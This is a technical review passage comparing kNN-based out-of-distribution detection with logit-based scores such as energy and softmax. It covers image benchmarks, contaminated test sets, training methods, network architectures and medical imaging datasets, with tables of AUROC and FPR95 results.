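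The choice of k may also contribute to the deficit. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Kuan and Mueller found that kNN's AUROC fell from 80.86% at k = 5 to 76.89% at k = 100, which is below softmax. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the OOD validation images for CIFAR come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also a near-OOD test set, although the validation and test classes do not overlap. For ImageNet, they come from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set. Tuning on these images therefore favours a k that suits near-OOD images on CIFAR and far-OOD images on ImageNet. This cannot affect softmax and maximum logit, which have no settings to tune. How much it lowers kNN's AUROC is unknown.

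Two other detectors in Zhang and colleagues' results help show whether the problem lies in the features or in how kNN uses them. ViM adds a term to the logits that grows as an image's features depart from the main directions of the training features. Like kNN, it beats energy on far-OOD data for all four ID datasets, but on near-OOD data only for CIFAR-10.

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMDS) is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. On ImageNet-1K, it scores higher than energy on near-OOD data (76.99% against 75.89%) but lower on far-OOD data (86.38% against 89.47%).

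The subtraction may explain this. It largely cancels whatever makes an image unusual for the dataset as a whole, such as strange colours or textures, and leaves a measure of how poorly the image fits its nearest class. An unknown dog breed is not unusual for ImageNet as a whole, so the subtraction makes its poor fit easier to detect. A far-OOD image is often easiest to detect by how unusual it is for the whole dataset, so the subtraction makes detection worse. RMDS uses the same ResNet-50 features as kNN, so the features must contain information about near-OOD images that kNN does not use well.

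### The original results, dataset by dataset

The kNN paper by Sun and colleagues is best known for its results with contrastive training. The results below are for its networks trained with cross-entropy, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. LSUN, iSUN, SUN and the two Places sets contain images of scenes. A lower FPR95 is better.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Energy FPR95 | kNN FPR95 | Energy AUROC | kNN AUROC |
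|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 54.41 | 27.97 | 91.22 | 95.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 55.23 | 26.74 | 89.37 | 94.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 27.52 | 24.68 | 95.59 | 95.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 42.77 | 47.84 | 91.02 | 89.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 10.19 | 18.50 | 98.05 | 96.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | **Average** | 38.02 | 29.15 | 93.05 | 94.55 |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 53.72 | 10.90 | 85.99 | 97.42 |
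| ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist | 55.72 | 59.77 | 89.95 | 85.89 |
| ImageNet-1K | SUN | 59.26 | 68.88 | 85.89 | 80.08 |
| ImageNet-1K | Places | 64.92 | 78.15 | 82.86 | 74.10 |
| ImageNet-1K | **Average** | 58.41 | 54.68 | 86.17 | 84.37 |

The four ImageNet entries for kNN actually average 54.43%, slightly below the printed 54.68%, but the difference does not affect any comparison.

On CIFAR-10, kNN has the better average on both metrics. Its lead of 1.5 points in AUROC is close to the 1.75 points that Zhang and colleagues found for far-OOD data. The lead comes from the house-number and texture images, and kNN does worse than energy on Places365 and LSUN.

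On ImageNet, kNN has a better (lower) average FPR95 than energy but a worse (lower) average AUROC. Its FPR95 lead comes entirely from Textures. Without that dataset, the average FPR95 is 68.9% for kNN and 60.0% for energy. kNN would accept about 109 of 1,000 texture images as in-distribution, compared with about 537 for energy. On Places, kNN would accept about 782 of 1,000 images, compared with about 649 for energy.

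The averages depend on how many of the OOD images are textures. Suppose a share t of them come from Textures and the rest come equally from the other three datasets. The average FPR95 is then:

- kNN: 10.9t + 68.9(1 − t)
- energy: 53.7t + 60.0(1 − t)

kNN and energy have equal FPR95 when t, the share of texture images among the out-of-distribution inputs, is about 17%, and kNN is better above that. For AUROC, the threshold is about 35%. The benchmark weights its datasets equally, so t is 25%, and kNN is better on FPR95 but not on AUROC. On this network, energy is the better choice for an operator who expects few texture-like images, whichever metric matters more.

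Plain softmax is a weaker baseline on these tests, with an average FPR95 of 66.95% on ImageNet and 57.67% on CIFAR-10. It still beats kNN on iNaturalist and Places when ImageNet is the in-distribution dataset.

### Textures, digits and scenes

For both ID datasets, kNN's lead is largest on images with an unusual overall appearance. A close-up of a woven surface contains no complete object, and a house number has shapes and colours that are rare in CIFAR-10. Scenes are more like the training photographs because they contain natural backgrounds and everyday objects.

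The original Mahalanobis distance shows a more extreme version of this pattern in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Sun and colleagues. Its FPR95 was 9.24% on SVHN and 23.21% on Textures, both better than kNN's, but 67.73% on LSUN and 83.50% on Places365.

It did even better on iSUN, with 6.02%, although iSUN also consists of scenes. Image processing may explain this exception. Researchers usually shrink iSUN pictures to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels, whereas the LSUN images here are crops. Zhang and colleagues left out some datasets because of visible artefacts, including resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. If the iSUN images have similar artefacts, a feature distance could detect the images from the artefacts alone.

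Kuan and Mueller's experiments on small greyscale images also fit the pattern. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and used handwritten digits as OOD data. kNN had an AUROC of 94.50%, compared with 73.69% for softmax.

This affects the far-OOD averages in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Three of the four far-OOD sets for CIFAR contain digits or textures, which favours kNN. The three sets for ImageNet-1K are Textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. If kNN's AUROC lead over energy on Textures were 11.4 points, as in Sun and colleagues' results, it would add 3.8 points to kNN's average lead. The actual average lead is only 0.71 points, so kNN would have to trail energy by an average of between four and five points on the other two sets. It is therefore too broad to describe kNN as better on far-OOD data for ImageNet.

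### How contaminated test sets affect the comparison

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked samples from Textures and SSB-hard and found that 25.6% and 41.6% of the images they could judge, respectively, were ID. Such images can distort the comparison because rejecting them is wrongly counted as correct.

Suppose a share c of an OOD set is really ID, and a detector treats those images just like other ID images. It then ranks them above ordinary ID images half the time, which gives:

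measured AUROC = (1 − c) × true AUROC + c × 50%

With c = 25.6%, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 87.2% on Textures. Its FPR95 would be about 24%, because it would accept 95% of the images that show an ID class. In the ImageNet experiments, kNN had a better measured AUROC (97.42%) and FPR95 (10.90%) than this. If the Textures images in those experiments had the same contamination as the checked sample, kNN must have rejected more than half of the images that show an ID class. It probably rejected them because they look like textures, and the benchmark counted these mistakes as successes.

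kNN would still beat energy on the genuine OOD images in Textures. In the least favourable case, every Textures image that kNN accepted was OOD, which gives it an FPR95 of 14.7% on the genuine ones. In the most favourable case for energy, it accepted every contaminated image, which leaves an FPR95 of 37.8%. With these two values and the other three datasets unchanged, the averages would be 55.4% for kNN and 54.4% for energy. This extreme case is unlikely, but it shows that contamination in a single dataset could be enough to reverse the average ranking.

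On SSB-hard, a perfect detector would reach only 79.2%. NINCO is almost free of contamination, so the highest possible near-OOD average on ImageNet-1K is about 90%. Contamination also shrinks the measured gap between two detectors if both treat the contaminated images as ordinary ID images. A true difference of 10 points on SSB-hard would then appear as 5.8, and kNN's near-OOD deficit of 4.79 points on ImageNet-1K would understate the true gap.

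For the CIFAR tests in *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, so contamination is a less likely explanation for the results.

Test sets can also be biased without being contaminated. Zhang and colleagues warn against using ImageNet-O because its creators selected images that fooled a ResNet-50 with a softmax detector. This selection is likely to put other logit-based scores at a disadvantage too. It probably explains part of kNN's 14-point lead over energy on ImageNet-O in tests by Yang and colleagues, who also used a ResNet-50.

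### When ID images change in appearance

Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC in the full-spectrum test for ImageNet-1K, which also counts blurred, redrawn or newly collected images of the training classes as in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues show the kNN and energy results only in a chart, but give exact numbers for softmax and SHE, a simpler distance-based detector. SHE stores one template feature vector per class and compares each new image with a template.

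| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |

The detectors do much worse on the changed images than these averages suggest. The full-spectrum test has 45,000 ordinary ID images and about 50,000 changed ones: 10,000 from ImageNet-C, 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. AUROC over the combined set is the weighted average of the AUROCs for the two parts, so the AUROC for the changed images alone can be calculated from the numbers above. Against near-OOD images, it is about 47% for softmax and 50% for SHE, so neither score separates changed pictures of known classes from similar unknown objects. Against far-OOD images, softmax reaches about 61% and SHE about 76%.

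Zhang and colleagues consider this a serious problem because a system that doesn't label flagged images would lose the benefit of a classifier that can handle changed ones. However, the ResNet-50 in these tests handles changed images poorly. Its accuracy fell from 76.18% on ordinary images to 54.35% on the combined set, which implies about 35% on the changed images. Many of the detector's "false alarms" would therefore have prevented a wrong label.

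Detectors face a different problem when the same change affects all incoming images, as when a camera lens gets dirty. Lee and colleagues tested this in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* by applying 15 types of severe corruption to both the ID and the OOD images. Their kNN detector used normalised features, with k = 50 for CIFAR-100 and k = 200 for ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC over five OOD datasets.

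| ID dataset | Images | Softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | clean | 75.29 | 77.06 | 76.79 | 81.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted | 61.62 | 64.15 | 64.31 | 65.35 |
| ImageNet | clean | 86.94 | 86.43 | 85.52 | 75.87 |
| ImageNet | corrupted | 72.81 | 75.67 | 76.15 | 37.77 |

On CIFAR-100, corruption reduces kNN's lead over energy from 4.4 points to about one. On ImageNet, kNN falls far below chance, scoring the corrupted OOD image as more in-distribution than the corrupted ID image in 62% of pairs. The logit-based scores lose between 9 and 14 points. kNN also loses its usual advantage on Textures, where its AUROC is 50.39%, compared with 78.16% for energy.

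Lee and colleagues suggest that information stored from clean training images no longer matches the corrupted test images. This mismatch could explain a fall towards 50%, but not a fall to 38%. For kNN to do worse than chance, corruption must push ID images further from the stored features than it pushes OOD images, and it is unclear why corruption would do this.

Differences between the two networks may explain why only the ImageNet detector collapsed. The CIFAR-100 network was a WideResNet trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted versions of each training image and so may keep the features of corrupted images close to those of clean ones. On the ImageNet network, RegNetY-16GF, kNN already performed poorly on clean images, with an FPR95 of 84.79% compared with 38.25% for energy.

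Methods that use stored training data do not always fail this badly. On the corrupted ImageNet images, the original Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 26.25%, but Mahalanobis++, which normalises the features first, reached 61.96%. Mahalanobis++ was still 14 points below energy on these images, although it had beaten energy by five points on the clean ones.

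## The effect of architecture and training

The kNN score and the logit-based scores both use features that a network learned for telling its training classes apart. Changing the training objective, architecture or pretraining dataset changes these features, which affects some scores more than others. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight ImageNet classifiers on 655 near-OOD images, kNN's AUROC ranged from 54% to 78%, while energy's ranged from 69% to 79%.

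### Supervised contrastive training

Cross-entropy loss falls as the correct logit rises above the others, but it does not require images of the same class to have similar features. In the earlier example with three features, the cat logit is the first feature and the truck logit is the second. Two cats with features (10, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 8) therefore have the same logits and the same loss. Their feature vectors are about 39 degrees apart, which is a distance of 0.66 after normalisation, so a kNN detector may flag one as out-of-distribution even if it has stored the other.

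Supervised contrastive training (SupCon) compares the images in a training batch with each other. The network turns every image into a vector of length 1, and the loss for one image is:

loss = − average over same-class images of log [exp(cosine with that image / τ) / sum of exp(cosine / τ) over all other images in the batch]

The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in cosine. Sun and colleagues used 0.1. Suppose a batch contains one other image of the same class, with a cosine of 0.8, and two images of different classes, with cosines of 0.6 and 0.2. The fraction in the formula is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If training reduces the cosine of 0.6 to 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.01.

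SupCon therefore trains the network on angles between images, which the kNN score also measures. The match is not exact, because the loss uses the 128 outputs of the projection head and kNN uses the penultimate features. SupCon also produces no logits, so developers must train a linear classifier on the finished features before the network can label images.

The table shows the average FPR95 from Sun and colleagues' experiments, which used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. SSD+ applies the Mahalanobis distance to normalised features.

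| ID dataset | Energy, cross-entropy | kNN, cross-entropy | kNN, SupCon | SSD+, SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.02 | 29.15 | 11.07 | 16.52 |
| ImageNet-1K | 58.41 | 54.68 | 38.47 | 63.24 |

With SupCon, kNN improved on all five OOD datasets for CIFAR-10, and its FPR95 on house numbers fell from 27.97% to 2.42%. On ImageNet, its FPR95 fell by 19 to 30 points on the three datasets where it had done worse than energy, to 30.18% on iNaturalist, 48.99% on SUN and 59.15% on Places. On Textures, which kNN already detected well, FPR95 rose from 10.90% to 15.55%.

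OOD images similar to the ID data remained difficult to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, kNN on SupCon features had an FPR95 of 38.83%. Its FPR95 was 1.78% on the usual version of LSUN but 21.52% on a harder version.

Some scores did not work well even with good features. On the same CIFAR-10 SupCon network, the local outlier factor, which compares the density around an image with the density around its neighbours, had an average FPR95 of 40.06%, and an isolation forest, another standard outlier detector, had one of 65.49%.

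Activation shaping can help kNN too. Clipping the SupCon features with *ReAct* reduced kNN's average FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.47% to 26.45%.

### Separating the score from the features

Sun and colleagues report logit-based results only for networks trained without contrastive learning, so comparing their best kNN result with energy changes both the score and the features. On CIFAR-10, the two results differ by 27.0 points in FPR95. Replacing energy with kNN on the cross-entropy network accounts for 8.9 of those points, and changing the training accounts for the other 18.1. On ImageNet, the change of score accounts for 3.7 points and the change of training for 16.2.

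Most of kNN's advantage over energy thus comes from the new features. Testing whether these features help kNN more than energy would also require computing energy from a linear classifier trained on them. If energy improved as much as kNN did, the gain would be a reason to train networks with SupCon, but not to choose kNN over energy.

On CIFAR-10, the SupCon networks also trained for longer, 500 epochs (passes through the training data) against 100 for cross-entropy. They were better classifiers too, with an accuracy of 95.07% against 94.21% on CIFAR-10 and 79.10% against 75.08% on ImageNet. Some of the improvement in detection may come from longer training or a generally better network.

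A different architecture can improve kNN about as much as SupCon does. Sun and colleagues also tested kNN on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet with cross-entropy. Its average FPR95 over the same four OOD datasets was 38.0%, compared with 38.5% for the SupCon ResNet-50. But the two networks had different strengths. The transformer's FPR95 was 7.30% on iNaturalist and 39.91% on Textures. kNN's usual advantage on textures may therefore depend on the network, although there are no logit-based results for this transformer.

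Müller and Hein's results also support this. kNN's FPR95 on the one SupCon network they tested was only about two points below its average over all 44 ImageNet networks, so many networks must produce features that suit kNN about as well without contrastive training.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary cross-entropy training can also produce compact classes if it continues long enough. Neural collapse is the name for four changes that researchers observe late in training:

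1. The features of each class shrink towards their average.
2. The class averages, measured from the average of all features, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, this is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees.
3. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average feature.
4. The classifier's decisions become the same as choosing the nearest class average.

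Complete collapse would make several scores nearly equivalent. All the stored features of a class would be identical, so the k-th nearest neighbour would be at the same distance as the nearest class average for any k up to the class size. If the average of all features is zero and the last layer has no bias terms, the maximum logit is the feature length times the weight length times the cosine to the nearest class average. The kNN score depends on the same cosine, so the two scores would differ only because the maximum logit also depends on the length of the image's feature.

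Collapse with this geometry can either help or hurt detection. Compact classes leave more empty space around them, and OOD images that land there are easy to detect. But training may also discard the information that distinguishes an unknown object from a known class. For example, one network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested what happens when training forces classes to be compact. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy plus CenterLoss, a penalty that grows with the distance between an image's feature and the centre of its class. Adding CenterLoss raised the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5. Accuracy increased slightly, from 93.11% to 93.40%, but average AUROC fell from 94.83% to 93.66%. AUROC dropped on all three OOD datasets: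 house numbers, noise and a selection of CIFAR-100 classes.

Ray concludes that compact features significantly harm detection, but the evidence is weak because it compares only one training run of each version. When Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five random seeds, its average AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. A different seed could therefore produce a difference as large as the reported loss of 1.17 points.

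This experiment also used a detector other than kNN. It computes a Mahalanobis distance on normalised features from two layers, and a small network combines this distance with the cosine similarity to the nearest class average and the entropy of the prediction. Ray trained the network partly on house numbers and noise, so its training data included examples of two of the three types of OOD data. One of Ray's explanations is that very compact features make the covariance matrix unreliable, which would not affect kNN because it doesn't use one. Ray's other explanation, that CenterLoss leaves less room between classes for detecting OOD images, could apply to kNN.

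Ray's study tests a plain kNN detector only on a separate network trained without CenterLoss. kNN's average AUROC was 89.67%, compared with 88.00% for energy. This network classified only 87.06% of the test images correctly, so Ray's comparison between kNN and the new detector reflects differences between the networks as well as between the scores.

The SupCon and CenterLoss results are compatible, since detection may depend on the space between classes as well as their compactness. Both losses pull each class together, but only SupCon also pushes different classes apart. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing kNN on otherwise identical networks trained with each loss.

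### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network such as a ResNet builds its features from small neighbouring regions of the image. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer, while the Swin transformer mostly combines patches within local windows. A ResNet's final features are never negative, because its last operation before averaging is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. These transformers end with layer normalisation, which rescales each image's features and leaves both positive and negative values.

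Yang and colleagues compared detectors on three ImageNet classifiers and averaged AUROC over eight OOD datasets. In the table, kNN uses all the training features. In the paper's main comparison, it uses only 1% of them, which lowers its AUROC on every network.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Maximum logit | 82.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
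| kNN | 79.5 | 77.8 | 85.9 |
| *ReAct* | 86.2 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| ASH | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |

kNN trails energy by 2.5 points on the ResNet-50 and 1.5 on the ViT, and leads by 1.9 on the Swin transformer. Yang and colleagues conclude that feature-based detectors lose the most when moving from convolutional networks to transformers. For kNN, that conclusion depends on the small store. With the full store, kNN does better relative to energy on both transformers than on the ResNet-50.

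These averages include ImageNet-O, which is probably biased against logit-based scores on a ResNet-50, so kNN's real deficit on that network may be larger than 2.5 points.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, kNN beat energy on both convolutional networks that Yang and colleagues tested, scoring 81.5% against 80.3% on a ResNet-18 and 80.8% against 77.2% on a WideResNet. The dataset therefore matters at least as much as whether a network is convolutional.

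ASH's performance depends far more on the architecture than kNN's does. On the ViT, its AUROC is well below chance, and it accepts 98.5% of OOD images at the usual threshold. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of the features. ASH sets the lowest activations to zero. This makes sense after ReLU, because most features are at or near zero and a few large ones carry most of the information. In a transformer, the lowest activations are strongly negative and can matter as much as the high ones.

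Suppose a transformer gives an ID image the features 1.5, −1.4, −0.3 and 0.2, and the weights for its class are 1, −1, 0 and 0. The logit is 1.5 + 1.4 = 2.9. If ASH removes the lowest half of the features, it discards −1.4 and −0.3, and the logit falls to 1.5. *ReAct* caps only very high values, so it keeps the −1.4. This may be why it still works on both transformers.

Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues support the explanation based on the features. On their test images, one version of ASH had an FPR95 of 95.9% with ConvNeXt-B, almost the same as the 95.7% with a ViT. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network, but it uses layer normalisation before its last layer, as transformers do. With a ResNet-50, the same version of ASH had an FPR95 of 86.4%, in line with the other scores on that network. An operator considering ASH should therefore check whether the features contain negative values,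 not just whether the network is convolutional.

kNN was also fairly reliable across architectures in two other studies. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, compares a ResNet-18 with CCT, a compact transformer. kNN, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM had low false positive rates in all the tasks, although the pattern was clearer on the ResNet. On a task with more ID classes, detectors that modify the network's activations began to outperform kNN. This agrees with *OpenOOD v1.5*, where kNN did worse relative to energy on near-OOD data as the number of classes grew.

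Detectors generally did better on the ResNet-18 than on CCT. *ICONIC-444* repeats an earlier benchmark's explanation that researchers developed and tuned most post-hoc detectors on ResNets. ASH's failure on transformers fits this explanation.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests detectors on OOD images that share a misleading characteristic, such as the background, with a training class. On average over five such datasets, kNN ranked second across many backbones, behind the paper's own detector. But kNN's performance depended strongly on its settings, which is another reason to retune k after changing the backbone.

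### Grouping detectors by statistical tests

Small differences in average AUROC can come from the choice of datasets or from random variation. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) therefore uses statistical tests to find groups of scores that perform equally well. It compares 20 types of score on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a ViT pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned. The ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

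The OOD datasets were sorted into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A dataset's group depends on the ID dataset. LSUN scenes and house numbers are both mid-OOD for CIFAR-10, but for Tiny ImageNet the scenes are near-OOD and the house numbers are far-OOD.

Instead of AUROC and FPR95, the study uses risk-coverage curves, which track errors as a looser threshold lets the system accept more images. AUGRC is the share of all images that the system wrongly accepts, averaged over all thresholds. AURC instead averages the share of accepted images that should have been rejected. Lower is better for both. The OOD detection tests exclude ID images that the network misclassified, so flagging them does not improve a detection score's results.

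The ranking takes four steps:

1. Rank the scores separately for each combination of OOD dataset, training method, ID dataset and metric. Ranks put all the combinations on the same scale, although the raw metric values vary widely between datasets.
2. Use a Friedman test to check whether the scores' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
3. If they do, compare every pair of scores, with a correction for the large number of comparisons.
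4. Find the largest groups in which no two scores differ significantly.

A score can belong to more than one group. If A is significantly better than C but B is indistinguishable from both, A and B form one group and B and C form another.

On VGG-13 with near-OOD data, the leading groups usually included energy, maximum logit and NNGuide, which multiplies energy by similarity to stored training features. Energy and maximum logit ranked lower on mid- and far-OOD data, and with more ID classes. NNGuide stayed near the top in these cases, along with CTM and fDBD. CTM measures the cosine between an image's features and the nearest class weights, while fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes.

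On the ViT, two different methods, GradNorm and kernel PCA reconstruction error, led for near-, mid- and far-OOD data. GradNorm measures how much the last layer's weights would change if training pushed the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how poorly an image's features fit the main patterns in the training features. For the separate task of detecting misclassified ID images, scores based on the softmax probabilities were best on both networks.

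The study did not test plain kNN. NNGuide is the closest score it included, but its results cannot show how well neighbour information works alone. On near-OOD data, energy was often in the leading groups too, so the neighbour information may have added little. NNGuide still did well on VGG-13 when energy fell behind, which is better evidence that neighbour information helps.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between the networks to neural collapse. On Tiny ImageNet, VGG-13's classes were compact and their averages lined up well with the last layer's weights, which suits scores that compare directions. The ViT's features had collapsed less on all the datasets, so class averages represented its classes less well.

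The two networks differed in more than architecture, because the ViT had been pretrained and VGG-13 had not. GradNorm's lead also does not extend to every transformer. In the ImageNet tests by Yang and colleagues, its AUROC was only 51.8% on ViT-B/16 and 39.3% on Swin-B. Those classifiers had 1,000 classes, while the ones in the statistical study had 200 or fewer. Yang and colleagues also used the ordinary version of GradNorm, whereas in the statistical study it benefited from first keeping only the main directions of the predicted class's features.

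On VGG-13, a similar projection improved some detectors on mid-OOD data, namely NNGuide and a score based on class averages. It keeps the directions that explain a chosen share of the variation in the training features and discards the rest. Unlike the earlier experiments on irrelevant directions, it needs no OOD images to choose the directions, so an operator can use it in practice.

### Large pretrained backbones

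Developers now often pretrain large image models on much more data than ImageNet-1K, then adapt them to its classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers, of which only the ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Their OOD images were the 655 mislabelled pictures from ImageNet's validation set. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned their features from large image collections without labels. The researchers left both networks unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of each.

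The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC.

| Backbone | Softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | GEN | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 / 71.8 | 87.0 / 71.8 | 88.9 / 71.5 | 86.3 / 71.4 | 91.5 / 54.1 |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0 / 71.7 | 73.6 / 70.8 | 73.4 / 69.1 | 77.3 / 72.8 | 85.5 / 66.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0 / 73.7 | 73.1 / 72.8 | 70.8 / 71.6 | 74.2 / 75.5 | 81.4 / 71.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3 / 73.5 | 71.5 / 71.5 | 69.9 / 70.8 | 71.0 / 75.1 | 78.6 / 76.9 |
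| ViT-B/16 | 78.3 / 75.5 | 74.4 / 78.6 | 74.5 / 78.3 | 76.0 / 79.2 | 83.5 / 69.5 |
| DINOv2-g/14 | 79.1 / 75.7 | 72.1 / 77.3 | 71.1 / 77.0 | 73.9 / 77.5 | 76.0 / 67.2 |
| EVA02-L | 70.5 / 74.4 | 67.8 / 72.0 | 67.2 / 68.9 | 67.0 / 77.9 | 75.3 / 78.3 |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2 / 75.3 | 71.6 / 79.4 | 70.8 / 79.2 | 73.1 / 79.6 | 84.0 / 73.7 |

Energy has a lower FPR95 than kNN on all eight backbones, averaging 73.3% against 82.0%. Even softmax has a lower FPR95 than kNN on every backbone except DINOv2. With 655 images, each FPR95 has a standard error of up to 1.95 points, so energy's 2.6-point lead on the ResNet-50 could be due to chance. Its lead on most of the other backbones is between 8 and 13 points.

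On ConvNeXtV2-L and EVA02-L, however, kNN has a higher AUROC than energy. On EVA02-L, this is true even though energy rejects 33% of the OOD images at the usual threshold and kNN only 25%. The reason is that, among the OOD images that pass, kNN ranks about 72% of ID–OOD pairs correctly, while energy ranks only about 55% correctly, little better than chance. At the usual threshold, energy is the better choice, but kNN may be better if the operator can accept rejecting more ID images.

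The Mahalanobis family did best overall, with the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight backbones. Its most consistent member was the relative Mahalanobis distance on normalised features, which had an average FPR95 of 70.3%. On the other two backbones, ViM led on DINOv2, and a score based on how often training images activate each feature led on SwinV2-B, only 0.1 points ahead of energy. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) also found the Mahalanobis family strong on a transformer, ViT-B/16, where the relative and original distances had average FPR95s of 43.40% and 44.43%, second and third behind the paper's own detector.

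The 655 images are unusually hard to detect, but kNN did not lead on easier ones either. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested EVA02-L on 14 other OOD datasets, including Textures, NINCO and SSB-hard. kNN was not the best of the 21 detectors on any of them, by either metric.

Better pretraining helped detection in general. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K reduced the best detector's FPR95 by an average of 4.7 points across seven pairs of otherwise matching models. This is only weak evidence about kNN in particular, because the best detector was usually from the Mahalanobis family.

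*Sparsity as a Key* noted in April 2026 that the literature lacked comprehensive OOD results for DINOv2. The table adds results for DINOv2 and DINOv3, though only on one small near-OOD dataset. kNN does worse than energy on both networks. Its FPR95 is 4.9 points higher on DINOv2 and 13.2 points higher on DINOv3, and its AUROC is 9.8 and 5.5 points lower, respectively.

On DINOv3, using the cosine to the nearest class average instead of the distance to individual training images reduced FPR95 from 84.0% to 67.5%, which is better than energy, so the features themselves are not the main problem. Class averages also beat kNN on the other seven backbones, by 4.6 to 7.5 points. The gap may be largest on DINOv3 because it was not trained to group images by ImageNet class. The features of same-class images can then vary with pose, background or style, and an OOD image may closely match a few of those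 images in these respects. Averaging over the class removes much of this variation.

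## Results on medical images, text and narrow training sets

Many classifiers in use sort data much narrower than everyday photographs, such as tissue samples, satellite images or news articles, into a handful of classes. On such data, kNN usually matches or beats softmax and energy scores. Its lead is largest when the OOD inputs come from a different source than the training data, and it shrinks to a few points or disappears when they are new classes from the same source.

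### Medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, compared 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets. They grouped the datasets into three benchmarks, each with its own classifier:

- **MIDOG** contains microscope images of tumour tissue. A ResNet-50 distinguishes dividing cells, cells that resemble them and other tissue. Near-OOD images show other types of cancer, and far-OOD images show cervical and breast cells with different stains.
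- **PhaKIR** contains video frames from gallbladder operations. A ResNet-18 names the surgical instrument or reports that there is none. Near-OOD frames show other instruments, and far-OOD frames show bowel polyps and eye surgery.
- **OASIS-3** contains MRI brain scans. A three-dimensional convolutional network separates healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease. Near-OOD scans show strokes or tumours, or come from CT instead of MRI. Far-OOD scans show hearts and abdomens.

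The table gives AUROC. In the "changed" rows, the image classes stay the same but the scanner, scan type or amount of surgical smoke differs. *OpenMIBOOD* counts flagging these images as a success, whereas the full-spectrum tests in *OpenOOD v1.5* count it as a mistake.

| ID dataset | OOD group | Softmax | Energy | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | changed | 53.37 | 54.46 | 57.97 |
| MIDOG | near | 55.90 | 56.85 | 61.63 |
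| MIDOG | far | 80.91 | 84.45 | 90.18 |
| PhaKIR | changed | 32.04 | 31.99 | 34.05 |
| PhaKIR | near | 50.16 | 40.18 | 55.44 |
| PhaKIR | far | 32.51 | 34.34 | 37.75 |
| OASIS-3 | changed | 36.95 | 33.86 | 98.78 |
| OASIS-3 | near | 53.50 | 49.39 | 97.66 |
| OASIS-3 | far | 78.45 | 69.65 | 100.00 |

kNN beats both logit-based scores in every row. On near-OOD data it ranks fifth of the 24 detectors, compared with 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K. The four detectors ahead of it also use features: two versions of the Mahalanobis distance, ViM, and Residual, which is the feature part of ViM without the logits.

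Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors on validation images from the near-OOD datasets they also used for testing. This favours kNN over softmax, which has no setting to tune, but it is unlikely to explain a 44-point gap on OASIS-3.

The number of classes may explain more of that gap. With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. The classifier places every scan, even one of a heart, on a scale from healthy to Alzheimer's disease, and softmax flags only those near the middle. GEN and temperature-scaled softmax depend on the same difference, and their AUROCs on OASIS-3 are identical to softmax's. The kNN score compares all the penultimate features, so it can detect differences unrelated to this scale.

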